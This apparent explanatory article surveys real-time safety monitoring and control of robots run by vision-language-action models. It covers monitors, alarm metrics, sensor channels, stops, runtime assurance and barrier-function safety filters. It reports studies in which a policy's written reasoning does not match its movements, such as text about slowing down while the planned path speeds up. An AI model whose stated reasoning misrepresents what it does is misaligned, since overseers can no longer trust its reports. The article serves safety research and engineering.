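# Real-time safety auditing of embodied AI agents

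## What is safety auditing of a robot while it acts?

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that senses an environment, acts in it and senses the results, in a continuous loop. Household robots, warehouse arms, delivery vehicles, drones and simulated robots can all be embodied agents. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of the field's safety problems, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for systems whose learned intelligence works through such a loop. This excludes some robots, such as a welding arm that repeats a fixed program.

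Real-time safety auditing means checking a robot while it operates for signs that it is causing harm or is about to, early enough for a person or another program to step in. Older robots needed less of this. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, the researcher Robey recalls that engineers could anticipate most of the risks, so it was often enough for a robot to shut down when it hit a preset limit. A robot that runs on a large learned model and takes orders in ordinary language will meet situations that nobody anticipated, so some of the checking has to happen while it acts.

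### From instruction to motor command

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that lets a two-armed robot handle requests such as "clean the kitchen". This request is too coarse to guide an arm's movements, so a high-level model first turns it into a subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door". The policy, a learned model that turns observations and a goal into actions, then receives the subtask, images from up to four cameras, a few seconds of earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints. It can also receive pictures of what the cameras should show a moment later, generated by a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action.

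The policy uses these inputs to generate an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands, in one step. A π0.7 chunk has 50 commands, which is one second of movement on a robot that runs 50 commands a second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images. A simple low-level feedback controller drives each joint towards the position that the current command specifies. The cameras record the door opening, and the loop starts again.

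A policy like this one, which turns camera images and a language instruction directly into motor commands, is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The VLM accounts for about four billion of π0.7's five billion parameters, and a smaller network attached to it generates the movements. A robot can also run a separate VLM as a planner. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a VLM called Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, works out the steps, coordinates with a VLA and tracks progress until the job is done. In one example, a humanoid is told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, and it walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it over.

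A robot always acts on slightly old images. The humanoid policy in *Language-Forcing* (2026) takes 91 milliseconds on average to turn its inputs into a chunk of actions, and the robot executes 20 actions, lasting 0.4 seconds, before it requests another chunk. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average age of the images behind a movement. If a robot executes *H* actions per chunk and waits the length of *L* actions for each new chunk, the average age is (*H* − 1)/2 + *L* actions. With five actions of 50 milliseconds each and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the average age is four actions, or 200 milliseconds. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 20 centimetres in that time.

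### Testing, monitoring, enforcement and review

The fridge-opening robot can be checked at four points. Before it ships, its maker can have it open several hundred doors in a laboratory. While it works, a runtime monitor (a component that checks a system during operation and raises an alarm) can compare each chunk with the camera images. An enforcement mechanism can block the chunk or slow the arm. Afterwards, an engineer can review the log.

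*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives exact definitions for most of this. A property is a function that takes the history of a system's inputs and outputs so far and returns a value, such as "satisfied", "violated" or "neither yet". A monitor is a program that computes this value for the history up to the present. A log auditor takes a record and computes the value for the history up to each step in turn, so a monitor can serve as a log auditor by being rerun over the record. A predictive monitor estimates the probability that some bad pattern will occur now or within the next *k* steps. An intervening monitor can also replace the system's next input or output, provided that the replacement does not raise the predicted probability of the bad pattern.

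Alamdari and colleagues tested their methods in text environments, where language-model agents planned parcel deliveries, cooked from recipes and took temperature readings. The definitions apply fairly easily to robots, but the measured results may not, because a text environment is described to the agent in words and doesn't change until the agent acts.

"Auditing" sometimes refers mainly to reviewing past behavior, which makes "real-time auditing" a slightly awkward phrase. Real-time auditing covers the monitor, any enforcement that depends on it, and the recording of information needed for later review. It excludes testing before deployment, although test runs often supply the data for setting the monitor's alarm threshold.

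A guardrail is a monitor that can block or change an action. A safety filter is a guardrail that changes a motor command as little as needed to satisfy a physical constraint, such as a minimum distance from a person. The fallback is the action or controller that takes over after a guardrail blocks an action. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping monitoring and intervention in separate layers, with one gate that sends a rejected plan back for replanning and another that screens motor commands. Google's planner instead combines monitoring and enforcement in a single model. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear.

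### Safe in which sense?

What a monitor should look for depends on the kind of danger, and Kim and colleagues distinguish three senses of safety. Action safety concerns how the robot physically carries out a movement, such as whether its arm hits the fridge, bends a joint past its limit or presses too hard. Decision safety concerns whether the behaviour makes sense given what the objects are. Setting a soft toy on a hot stove is unsafe in this sense, even if the motion is smooth and free of collisions. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over repeated contact. A robot that reaches past someone's face for the fridge handle without warning can make that person flinch, or step the wrong way next time, even if the task is sensible and the robot keeps to the permitted distance and speed.

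Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, illustrates why the first sense does not include the second. Pouring boiling water from a kettle involves the same tilt, flow rate and trajectory whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a monitor that receives only joint positions and motor forces cannot tell these apart. Conversely, Kim and colleagues point out that a model which reasons about meaning lacks the real-time enforcement needed to prevent a collision, and they conclude that no single mechanism will cover all three senses.

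A task failure means that the robot does not achieve what someone asked of it, whether or not anyone was in danger. A safety violation means that the robot causes harm or breaks a safety constraint, which can happen even in a run that otherwise succeeds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that robots from the humanoid maker Figure completed 56% of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. The remaining 44% are task failures, but the result doesn't show how many involved any danger, because a badly folded towel would count the same as a lamp knocked onto a child. Researchers can collect hundreds of task failures but hardly any serious safety violations, so it is worth checking which of the two a monitor's published score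 refers to.

### Why tests before deployment leave a gap

Testing works best where the robot's surroundings don't change. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that warehouse picking was already in commercial use. Roboticists interviewed for the review estimated its reliability at above 99%, and possibly as high as 99.9%. A warehouse operator can design the building around the robot. Homes change all the time, and the review found that most household manipulation had not left the laboratory. Developers rarely showed that a skill transferred to new objects or rooms. This difficulty is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or calibrated on and those in which it is used. Kim and colleagues go further and argue that exhaustive testing is infeasible for robots with open-ended tasks. They offer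 no measurements to support this, but it is hard to see how a maker could test every request a user might make.

Ruling out rare accidents through testing takes many runs. If a robot completes 300 test runs without an accident, its maker can rule out an accident rate above 1% with 95% confidence, because a robot with that rate would complete 300 independent runs without an accident only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 accident-free runs. The runs must also resemble real use, and strictly speaking the count restarts whenever the software changes.

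In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied such software changes over six rounds of upgrades on a simulated robot arm. They tested each new version in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and then in shadow deployment, where it runs without controlling the robot. By the team's count, shadow deployment exposed 40% of the regressions that the sandbox had missed. The experiment ran entirely in a simulator, so tests in a real kitchen could well have exposed more.

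Simulators also sometimes leave out basic things. In several widely used manipulation benchmarks the scene is static, so a slow policy finishes later but succeeds just as often. When Wen and colleagues set the objects moving at ten centimetres per second and added a delay of 100 milliseconds, success fell from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another.

### How a robot differs from a software agent

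Software agents need monitoring for some of the same reasons. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for monitoring agents that schedule meetings or book flights because their real-time actions directly cause incidents. But an overseer of such an agent can often hold a payment until a person approves it, try a command on an isolated copy of the system, or restore a database from a backup. The intervening monitor of Alamdari and colleagues relies on being able to wait before an output is used. It can reject an output and draw new ones until one passes, and it estimates risk by letting the model continue several times and counting the continuations that break a rule.

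Pausing is only partly useful as a safety measure for a robot. The arm can hold still while a falling glass keeps falling, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of boiling water over someone's feet does not make that person safer. Wen and colleagues found that even short pauses to wait for inference disrupt tasks that need continuous motion.

For a robot, a sandbox gives only an estimate of what an action would do. A policy can propose ten action chunks about as easily as a language model can propose ten sentences, but predicting where each would lead requires a simulator or a world model, and the prediction is only as good as that model. The log is also an estimate, because it records what the sensors registered and what the software inferred from it, and both can be wrong about what happened in the room.

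Most of a robot's physical actions cannot be rolled back. A robot can close a fridge door it has opened, for example, but cannot unspill water. Feng and colleagues call physical actions "typically irreversible" and therefore treat recovery after a failure as a separate requirement. Qin and colleagues report successful rollback in 79.8% of the cases where a new software version drifted after activation, but this restores the previous version of the software and does not repair any physical damage the new one caused.

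Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson suggest on the Effective Altruism Forum that embodiment may make rollback, sandboxing and shut-off much harder. They seem right to say "may" about shut-off, since a wheeled robot in an empty warehouse aisle can nearly always stop where it is, but a drone in the air cannot.

### Counting alarms

Because there are so few ways to undo a mistake, it matters a lot how often the alarm is right. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs of the fridge task, 20 went badly.

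| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable runs | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of bad runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs in which it raises an alarm, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Plain accuracy would be 88%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score 80%. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the detection rate with the share of acceptable runs in which the monitor raises no alarm. This monitor's balanced accuracy is (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 50%.

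The chance that a given alarm is genuine also depends on how common bad runs are, so none of these figures measures it. In the table, 16 of 24 alarms are genuine. If only one run in 100 goes badly and both rates stay the same, 10,000 runs will produce 80 genuine alarms and 990 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 will be genuine.

Most monitors compute a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more acceptable ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates bad runs from good ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. If two bad runs score 0.9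 and 0.6, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. Even with a high AUROC, the operator must still pick a threshold, and one that worked in the test runs may work badly in a new setting, such as a different kitchen.

A monitor's reported performance can depend heavily on how alarms are counted. An alarm is early if it precedes the failure, and a detection rate that includes alarms raised after a dropped glass has hit the floor makes the monitor look better than it is. False-alarm rates also differ greatly depending on whether they are measured per check or per run. A monitor that checks one chunk every half-second makes 600 checks in a five-minute task. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent,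 about 45% of faultless runs will contain at least one. The true share would probably be lower, because checks on neighbouring chunks tend to err together.

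## What signals can a monitor observe?

A monitor computes its score from the signals its builders connect to it. A robot that runs on a VLA provides eight main kinds of signal, from the instruction it receives to the timestamps on its messages. The rates below are typical of research robots and vary with the hardware.

| Channel | Usual update rate | Access required | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
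|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Once per task | The robot's input | A harmful or ambiguous request | How the robot will carry it out |
| Written plan or reasoning | Once per subtask or chunk, often seconds apart | The policy's text output | A false claim about the scene, an unsuitable next step | Whether the movement will follow the text |
| Internal activations | Once per chunk | The inside of the running model | Patterns that preceded earlier failures | What an unfamiliar pattern means |
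| Proposed actions | A new chunk every 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | The policy's output | Excessive speed, a joint near its limit | The consequences, unless the scene is known |
| Cameras | About 30 images a second | The robot's video feed or a separate camera | Objects, people, spills | Force, and anything out of view |
| Joint and force sensors | 30 to 500 readings a second | The robot's controller or an added sensor | Collisions, jams, lost contact | What or whom the robot is touching |
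| Human proximity | Tens of readings a second | A scanner or depth camera | The distance to a person | What the robot is holding, what the person will do |
| Computer health and timing | With every message | System logs and clocks | Old images, late commands, a dead sensor | Whether a punctual command is safe |

### Instructions and written reasoning

The instruction is the first signal a monitor can observe, and it gives the least information about how the robot will move. A monitor can refuse "throw the knife to the child" before the robot moves, but it can't tell from "bring me my tea" whether the robot will carry the mug safely or drop it.

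Some VLAs also write a few sentences before each action chunk about what the cameras show, what the robot is holding and what it should do next. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to check this text before the robot moves. It receives the policy's camera images and the text so far, and estimates the probability that the finished text will describe the scene correctly and propose a suitable action. For training and testing, a VLM judged which texts were correct. For Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy, the monitor flagged 86.4% of the incorrect texts and 10.3% of the correct ones. For DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, the figures were 83.6% and 13.4%. Some of this success may be specific to the VLM that judged the texts, because the monitor flagged only 71.2% of the incorrect texts when a different VLM judged 100 of the driving scenes.

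Detecting a false statement in a policy's text does little for safety if the text has no bearing on the robot's movement. Karnik and colleagues tested this in 1,509 simulated episodes with DeepThinkVLA, comparing each stated intention to grasp or release something with the movement of the gripper's fingers over the next ten actions. The fingers moved more than two millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1% they hardly moved. Those cases are weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a policy can write "pick up the bowl" while the arm is still on its way and the fingers have no reason to close yet. Movement in the opposite direction is harder to explain. When the stated intention was to release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

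The team then replaced the robot's text with correct text, gibberish or no text, and let the robot continue. Over 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. A sample this small could hide a true effect of about ten percentage points. The substitutions changed between 19% and 27% of the gripper commands, so the text has some influence, but the changes were not clearly related to the text's meaning.

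In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, changing the text changed the planned path. In one scene the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight on. Substituting a text about the arrow made the planned path slow towards a stop. Steering the text towards correct statements cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult simulated clips, although the drop across all 888 clips, from 16.2% to 15.3%, was not statistically significant.

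The paths that driving policies plan do not reliably match their stated justifications either. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used a VLM to compare the two in about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. They agreed in 43% of scenes for a policy that had only learned to imitate demonstrations, and in 71% after further training that rewarded agreement. The team also inserted hazards into 66 scenes. In one, with a cyclist in the road, a policy generated text about slowing down but planned a path that sped up.

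Agreement between text and movement does not prove that the text caused the movement. A policy can derive both from the same images by separate routes, in which case the two will match in ordinary scenes but may disagree in unusual ones. Among the three driving models tested in *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ORION's text agreed best with its actions, but interventions on the text showed that it was not causing them. Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less with its actions but had a strong causal effect on them.

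A robot can plan correctly and still make the wrong movement. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Do What You Say* that their policy's written plans were 100% accurate on familiar simulated tasks, and that most failures arose when the policy turned a plan into actions. For example, the plan might name the soup, but the robot picks up the cream cheese. Their method samples ten action sequences, simulates each one and has a VLM compare the predicted final image with the plan, which takes 347 milliseconds. The predictions came from copies of the simulator the robot was acting in, which real robots don't have.

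This evidence suggests that a monitor can reasonably check an agent's written reasoning for mistakes about the scene. The reasoning provides little information about the agent's next movement unless tests on that particular policy have shown that editing the text changes its actions.

### Looking inside the policy

Many VLAs turn images into movements without writing anything. Some language models now reason in internal vectors (lists of numbers) because long written reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute. Without written reasoning, a monitor has no claim such as "the gripper is holding the mug" to check against the camera images before the arm moves. A reviewer watching video of an arm reaching across a table also cannot tell whether the policy was reaching for the mug or the plate behind it.

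The information may still be present inside the model. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) added the correct answer to questions for small language models and tested whether a monitor could tell when this hint had changed the model's reply. A classifier that read the model's activations (the numbers passing through its network) performed well most consistently, whether the model reasoned in words or in vectors. Monitors that read written reasoning could match it on mathematics, where the written steps sometimes failed to lead to the answer. Translating the vectors back into text closed the gap on mathematics but not on common-sense questions. Nobody has shown that this carries over to robots, and the method requires access to the activations.

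An auditor with white-box access can read a policy's weights and activations, while one with black-box access can only supply inputs and record outputs. Outside auditors, such as insurers or government inspectors, may well get only black-box access, since weights are valuable and easy to copy. They can still mount separate cameras and force sensors, record the commands and read any text that the policy produces, which is all that the monitor of Karnik and colleagues needs. Their method for correcting the text chooses among the policy's ten most likely next words or word fragments, so it also requires the policy's probabilities for them and a way to alter the output.

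An auditor must be able to edit a model's reasoning text to find out whether it drives the model's movements. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports such edits on four driving models. The study left out three others because their designs did not allow a change to the generated reasoning alone. An auditor who has only recorded text and movements can measure how well the two agree, and ORION looked best by that measure. A developer could let auditors rerun a recorded scene with edited text without giving them the weights, and auditors would probably learn more from this than from additional logs.

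### Proposed actions and camera images

A monitor can check an action chunk for excessive speed or out-of-range joint angles before the chunk reaches the motors. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that the command alone cannot show whether a movement is safe. The same command could tip a kettle over a mug or over a child's hand.

Cameras supply much of the missing context, but contact often happens out of their view or looks almost the same as no contact. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a detector trained on 3,700 camera images, mostly of normal operation, and tested on a robot reaching for a door handle. The detector detected a person's hand that briefly got in the way, but in another run missed the gripper colliding with the handle.

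### Force, touch and joint sensing

Joint sensors measure the angle and speed of each joint. A force sensor at the wrist typically measures pushes along three axes and twists around them, and touch sensors in the fingertips measure pressure where the hand meets an object. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that some VLAs receive only camera images and no joint readings, so a monitor connected to these sensors can have evidence that the policy lacks.

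Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAIA*, measured how much force readings add. They recorded 2,852 runs of a real arm on 18 tasks that involve contact, such as inserting plugs and wiping surfaces, with cameras at 30 images a second and a wrist sensor at 120 readings a second. Annotators marked the frames in which the interaction departed from what the task should look like, whether or not the robot recovered. The team trained a world model on normal runs to predict the video and forces that the next 50 control steps (about 1.7 seconds) of planned actions would produce. A small classifier then used these predictions to estimate whether an anomaly was coming. Balanced accuracy rose clearly once the system had force readings:

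| Inputs | Familiar tasks | New tasks, after ten training runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| Cameras and planned actions | 0.665 | 0.648 |
| Cameras, planned actions and force | 0.765 | 0.710 |

Among familiar tasks, wiping improved most when force data was added to camera and action data, with its score rising from 0.604 to 0.743. This makes sense because a cloth hovering just above a table looks much like one pressing on it. Adding force data made no real difference on new tasks with hinged or sliding objects.

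The full system gave a sustained warning before 46% of the anomalies on familiar tasks. The median lead for these warnings was 28 steps, or about 0.9 seconds. Anomalies were more common in the test than they would be in ordinary work, since 1,817 of the runs contained one and people had caused many of them on purpose.

For comparison, Qiao and colleagues tested a detector that reads the policy's internal activations. White-box access did not make up for unfamiliar tasks in this test: the detector scored 0.724 on familiar tasks but 0.495 on new ones, which is no better than chance. It had no training runs from the new tasks, so the fair comparison is with their own system without those runs, which scored 0.615.

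A monitor can also detect failures from force and motion readings, without cameras. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) recorded the tool's position, speed and contact force 500 times a second. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct short stretches of normal operation, expecting it to reconstruct unfamiliar readings badly. They set the alarm threshold at the largest reconstruction error on normal runs that the network had not seen. In the plug-insertion task, the learned policy ran at up to five cycles a second, so the monitor received about 100 readings for each policy decision.

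Detection performance depended heavily on the fault. AUROC exceeded 0.99 when a person pushed the arm or the plug was missing, but fell to 0.78 when the workpiece had shifted and to 0.52, close to chance, when a screw was missing. In polishing, where forces vary a lot even in normal runs, AUROC was 0.14 for the wrong grade of sandpaper, meaning the detector usually rated faulty runs as more normal than good ones. During live operation, even a slightly different starting position caused false alarms. Force sensing seems well suited to detecting sudden, hard contact, but much less suited to detecting faults that don't cause it.

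Cameras can help detect some of those less obvious faults. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* (Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) combines a VLM that monitors the surroundings with a detector for unusual forces and motions, and uses whichever is more confident. On household and industrial tasks, this cut detection delay by 60% compared with the individual detectors.

### People nearby and the computer itself

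Laser scanners, depth cameras and pressure-sensitive mats can measure how close a person is without input from the policy. Their coverage depends on where the installer puts them. A scanner near the floor detects legs but misses a hand reaching across a table.

The last channel covers the state of the robot's own system, including the age of each image, the delay of each command, missing messages and motor temperature. It matters because the other channels can look normal when their data are out of date. If a camera freezes on an image of an empty table, a monitor that uses only images will keep reporting that the table is empty, but the timestamp will show that the image is old.

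### Why every reading is an estimate

The signals a monitor observes can be wrong or incomplete. A force sensor's zero point can drift as it warms up, so it may register a light push when the hand is touching nothing. A joint sensor can report the correct angle without detecting that the finger itself has bent. A box in front of a camera hides anyone behind it, and an agent's written reasoning can be false. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) distinguishes the state that the software estimates from the true physical state, and uses "silent failure" for cases where the software permits an action based on a wrong or inadequate estimate while everything appears to be working.

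One of Or's examples is a warehouse robot whose outdated map shows a clear aisle. The planner proposes a shortcut, the instruction is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed. If the robot then hits a pallet, the log will show a permitted movement down a clear aisle, because it records the aisle as represented in the software. A separate camera or a timestamp on the map could expose the error, but a second monitor reading the same map would miss it.

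### A slipping mug

Suppose a robot is passing a mug of hot tea over a table, 20 centimetres above a person's resting hand. At time zero the wet handle starts to slide. Half a second later the mug leaves the robot's fingers, and 0.2 seconds after that it hits the hand.

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of tea over a person's hand when the mug starts to slip from its gripper. The instruction, "bring me my tea", gives no sign of the danger. A proximity sensor with a view of the table detects the hand before the slip begins, which is reason enough to take another route, but it can't detect the failing grip. Fingertip touch sensors would probably register the slip first, within a few hundredths of a second, as the pressure at the contact changes. A wrist sensor still registers most of the mug's weight while the mug slides slowly, so its clearest signal comes half a second after the slip begins,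 when the weight disappears. Cameras might show the mug moving after 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, or later if the gripper hides the handle. Timing data can reveal that the video is running 0.3 seconds late, but it can't be used to detect the slip itself.

The policy's activations and proposed actions cannot reflect the slip until the policy computes a new chunk from newer images. If it starts a chunk every 0.4 seconds and takes 0.1 seconds to compute it, that happens between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds after the slip begins. Written reasoning arrives last. The policies that Karnik and colleagues tested took two to five seconds per step with text correction switched on, so the next sentence would arrive well after the tea had spilled. It might also be wrong. In one of their simulated scenes, the policy wrote that the robot was holding a moka pot when its gripper was empty.

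## Which checks can stop an unsafe movement?

A robot that takes seconds to write a sentence about a slipping mug is too slow to prevent a spill. Checks that can stop a movement in time run between the policy and the motors, and the ones nearest the motors are the simplest.

### Stops and limits

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button or pulling a cord. A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a laser scanner, light curtain or pressure mat detects that someone has entered the workspace, and the robot stays still until the area is clear. On industrial robots, both usually run through dedicated safety circuits, separate from the computer that runs the policy, so a policy that has misread the scene cannot override them. Some stops cut power to the motors at once and let brakes clamp the joints. Others bring the arm to a controlled stop, then either cut the power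 or leave the motors on so that the arm can hold its position.

A robot that works beside people can't stop every time somebody comes near, so it also needs limits on how hard it can hit them. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, as Feng and colleagues describe it, lists limits on force, pressure and energy for the human body. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed, so slowing down reduces it sharply. An arm with an effective mass of five kilograms carries 2.5 joules at one metre per second, but only 0.1 joules at 0.2 metres per second. Pressure needs its own limit because it depends on the contact area as well as the force. A force of 50 newtons produces 200 times as much pressure through a corner of 0.1 square centimetres as through a padded surface of 20 square centimetres.

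These limits mainly protect people from the robot's own body. A force limit chosen for a padded gripper offers little protection once the gripper is holding a knife, and an arm that moves slowly and with little force can still pour tea on someone.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

Runtime assurance lets a complex controller run the robot while conditions allow, and hands over to a simple, trusted controller when they don't. The classic design, the Simplex architecture, has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified (a VLA, for instance), a simple controller that engineers understand well, and a switch that decides which of the two drives the motors. Engineers need to verify only the switch and the simple controller, which helps because a policy with billions of parameters is hard to verify.

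The switch has to act while the simple backup controller can still prevent a failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a precise rule. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and reaches a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The filter accepts a proposed action only if it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

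With a recoverability check, a robot that starts in a recoverable state will remain in one, because it takes either an action that passed the check or the next step of an existing rescue plan. Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a wall and its backup controller works by braking. One more step at full speed might leave the robot clear of the wall but moving too fast to stop before reaching it. A check for collisions at the next position would accept that step, but the recoverability check would reject it.

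The argument depends on the filter having the robot's correct present state and correctly predicting the next one. It also depends on a good backup action being available, which is less certain for an arm lifting a full pan than for a wheeled robot that can brake.

### Turning a safe distance into a speed limit

A control barrier function lets a filter slow the robot gradually instead of switching controllers at the last moment. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. To keep a gripper at least 0.5 metres from a person's hand, they can set *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance in metres. The robot must then always satisfy

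d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive rate constant. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to the margin that remains. Or gives a more general version, in which a suitable increasing function of *h* replaces *γh*.

The condition works because the margin never reaches zero, even if a robot that starts inside the safe region always uses its full allowance. In that worst permitted case, d*h*/d*t* = −*γh*, so the margin decays exponentially as *h*(*t*) = *h*(0)e^(−*γt*). A robot that approaches more slowly keeps a larger margin, and a robot that starts at the edge, where *h* = 0, may not move any closer.

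If the hand is still and the gripper approaches it at speed *v*, the distance shrinks at that speed, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5). With *γ* = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, and 0.1 metres per second from 0.6 metres away. If the hand is also moving towards the gripper at 0.2 metres per second, the robot may move at only 0.1 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, because their combined speed must not exceed 0.3 metres per second.

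The filter can allow unsafe movement if its distance measurement is wrong. If the hand is 0.8 metres away but the sensor reads 1.2, the filter allows 0.7 metres per second, more than twice the correct limit. If the error persists, the filter will let the gripper approach until the sensor reads 0.5 metres, when the hand is 0.1 metres away.

### Choosing the nearest permitted action

The barrier condition determines which actions are permitted, and the safety filter picks one of them. This choice can be described as a projection, so the filter returns the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Suppose the policy proposes moving at 0.6 metres per second towards the hand and 0.2 metres per second sideways, and the limit on approach speed is 0.3 metres per second. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.3 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Stopping the arm would also satisfy the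 limit, but would change the action more than necessary. If the proposed action is already permitted, the filter passes it on unchanged.

A stricter filter permits an action only if it satisfies the constraints in every state consistent with the sensor readings and their margin of error. If the sensor reads 1.2 metres and could be wrong by 0.4, the hand may be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.6 metres away, so the filter uses 0.8 metres and allows a speed of 0.3 metres per second.

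This slows the arm unnecessarily whenever the reading is right. With a reading of 0.8 metres and the same uncertainty, the hand could be as near as 0.4 metres, so the filter would make the arm back away at 0.1 metres per second from a hand that is probably at a safe distance. The guarantee also holds only if the actual error falls within the assumed range. If the engineers had assumed an error of at most 0.1 metres, the filter would have allowed 0.6 metres per second in the first case, still twice the correct limit.

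### A barrier function on a VLA

A barrier function needs distances, but a VLA works from images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called AEGIS that estimates these distances from camera data. A VLM receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply a cloud of points on its surface. The software then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points and puts another ellipsoid around the robot's hand. The gap between the two ellipsoids serves as *h*, with a rate constant of 10 per second. Once the obstacle is located, correcting a command takes 0.356 milliseconds.

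The team tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects near the target or in the arm's path. The filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to fetch. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

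Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose the hand and the right obstacle, yet 31.1% of the filtered episodes still included a collision. Sometimes the VLM picked the wrong object, the detector misplaced the obstacle, or the software trimmed away too much of it. One cleaning step discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which removes stray readings but can also remove the edge of a box. The robot's elbow and forearm could also collide because the filter constrained only the hand.

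### Filters that learn what counts as danger

Keeping the contents of a bag from spilling is hard to express as a formula, unlike keeping a set distance from a milk carton. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) proposes learning such constraints from recordings. Its filter works in the internal representation of a world model. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, *z*, and predicts the next latent state from an action.

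Engineers first train a classifier on recordings of safe and failed runs. It gives each latent state a score *l*(*z*), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures such as a spill. A second network then learns a value *V*(*z*) by practising inside the world model. This value is the worst score that the robot will meet from now on if it does its best to stay safe. Leaving aside a discount factor used in training, it satisfies

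*V*(*z*) = min{*l*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

where the maximum is over the available actions and *z*′ is the latent state that each one leads to. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure, even if nothing has spilled yet. During operation, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and checks its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead, and otherwise a learned safety policy takes over. This is runtime assurance with learned parts, in which a positive *V* marks the states that the network considers recoverable. A later version, *AnySafe* (2025), lets the user specify the forbidden outcome during operation by supplying an image of it.

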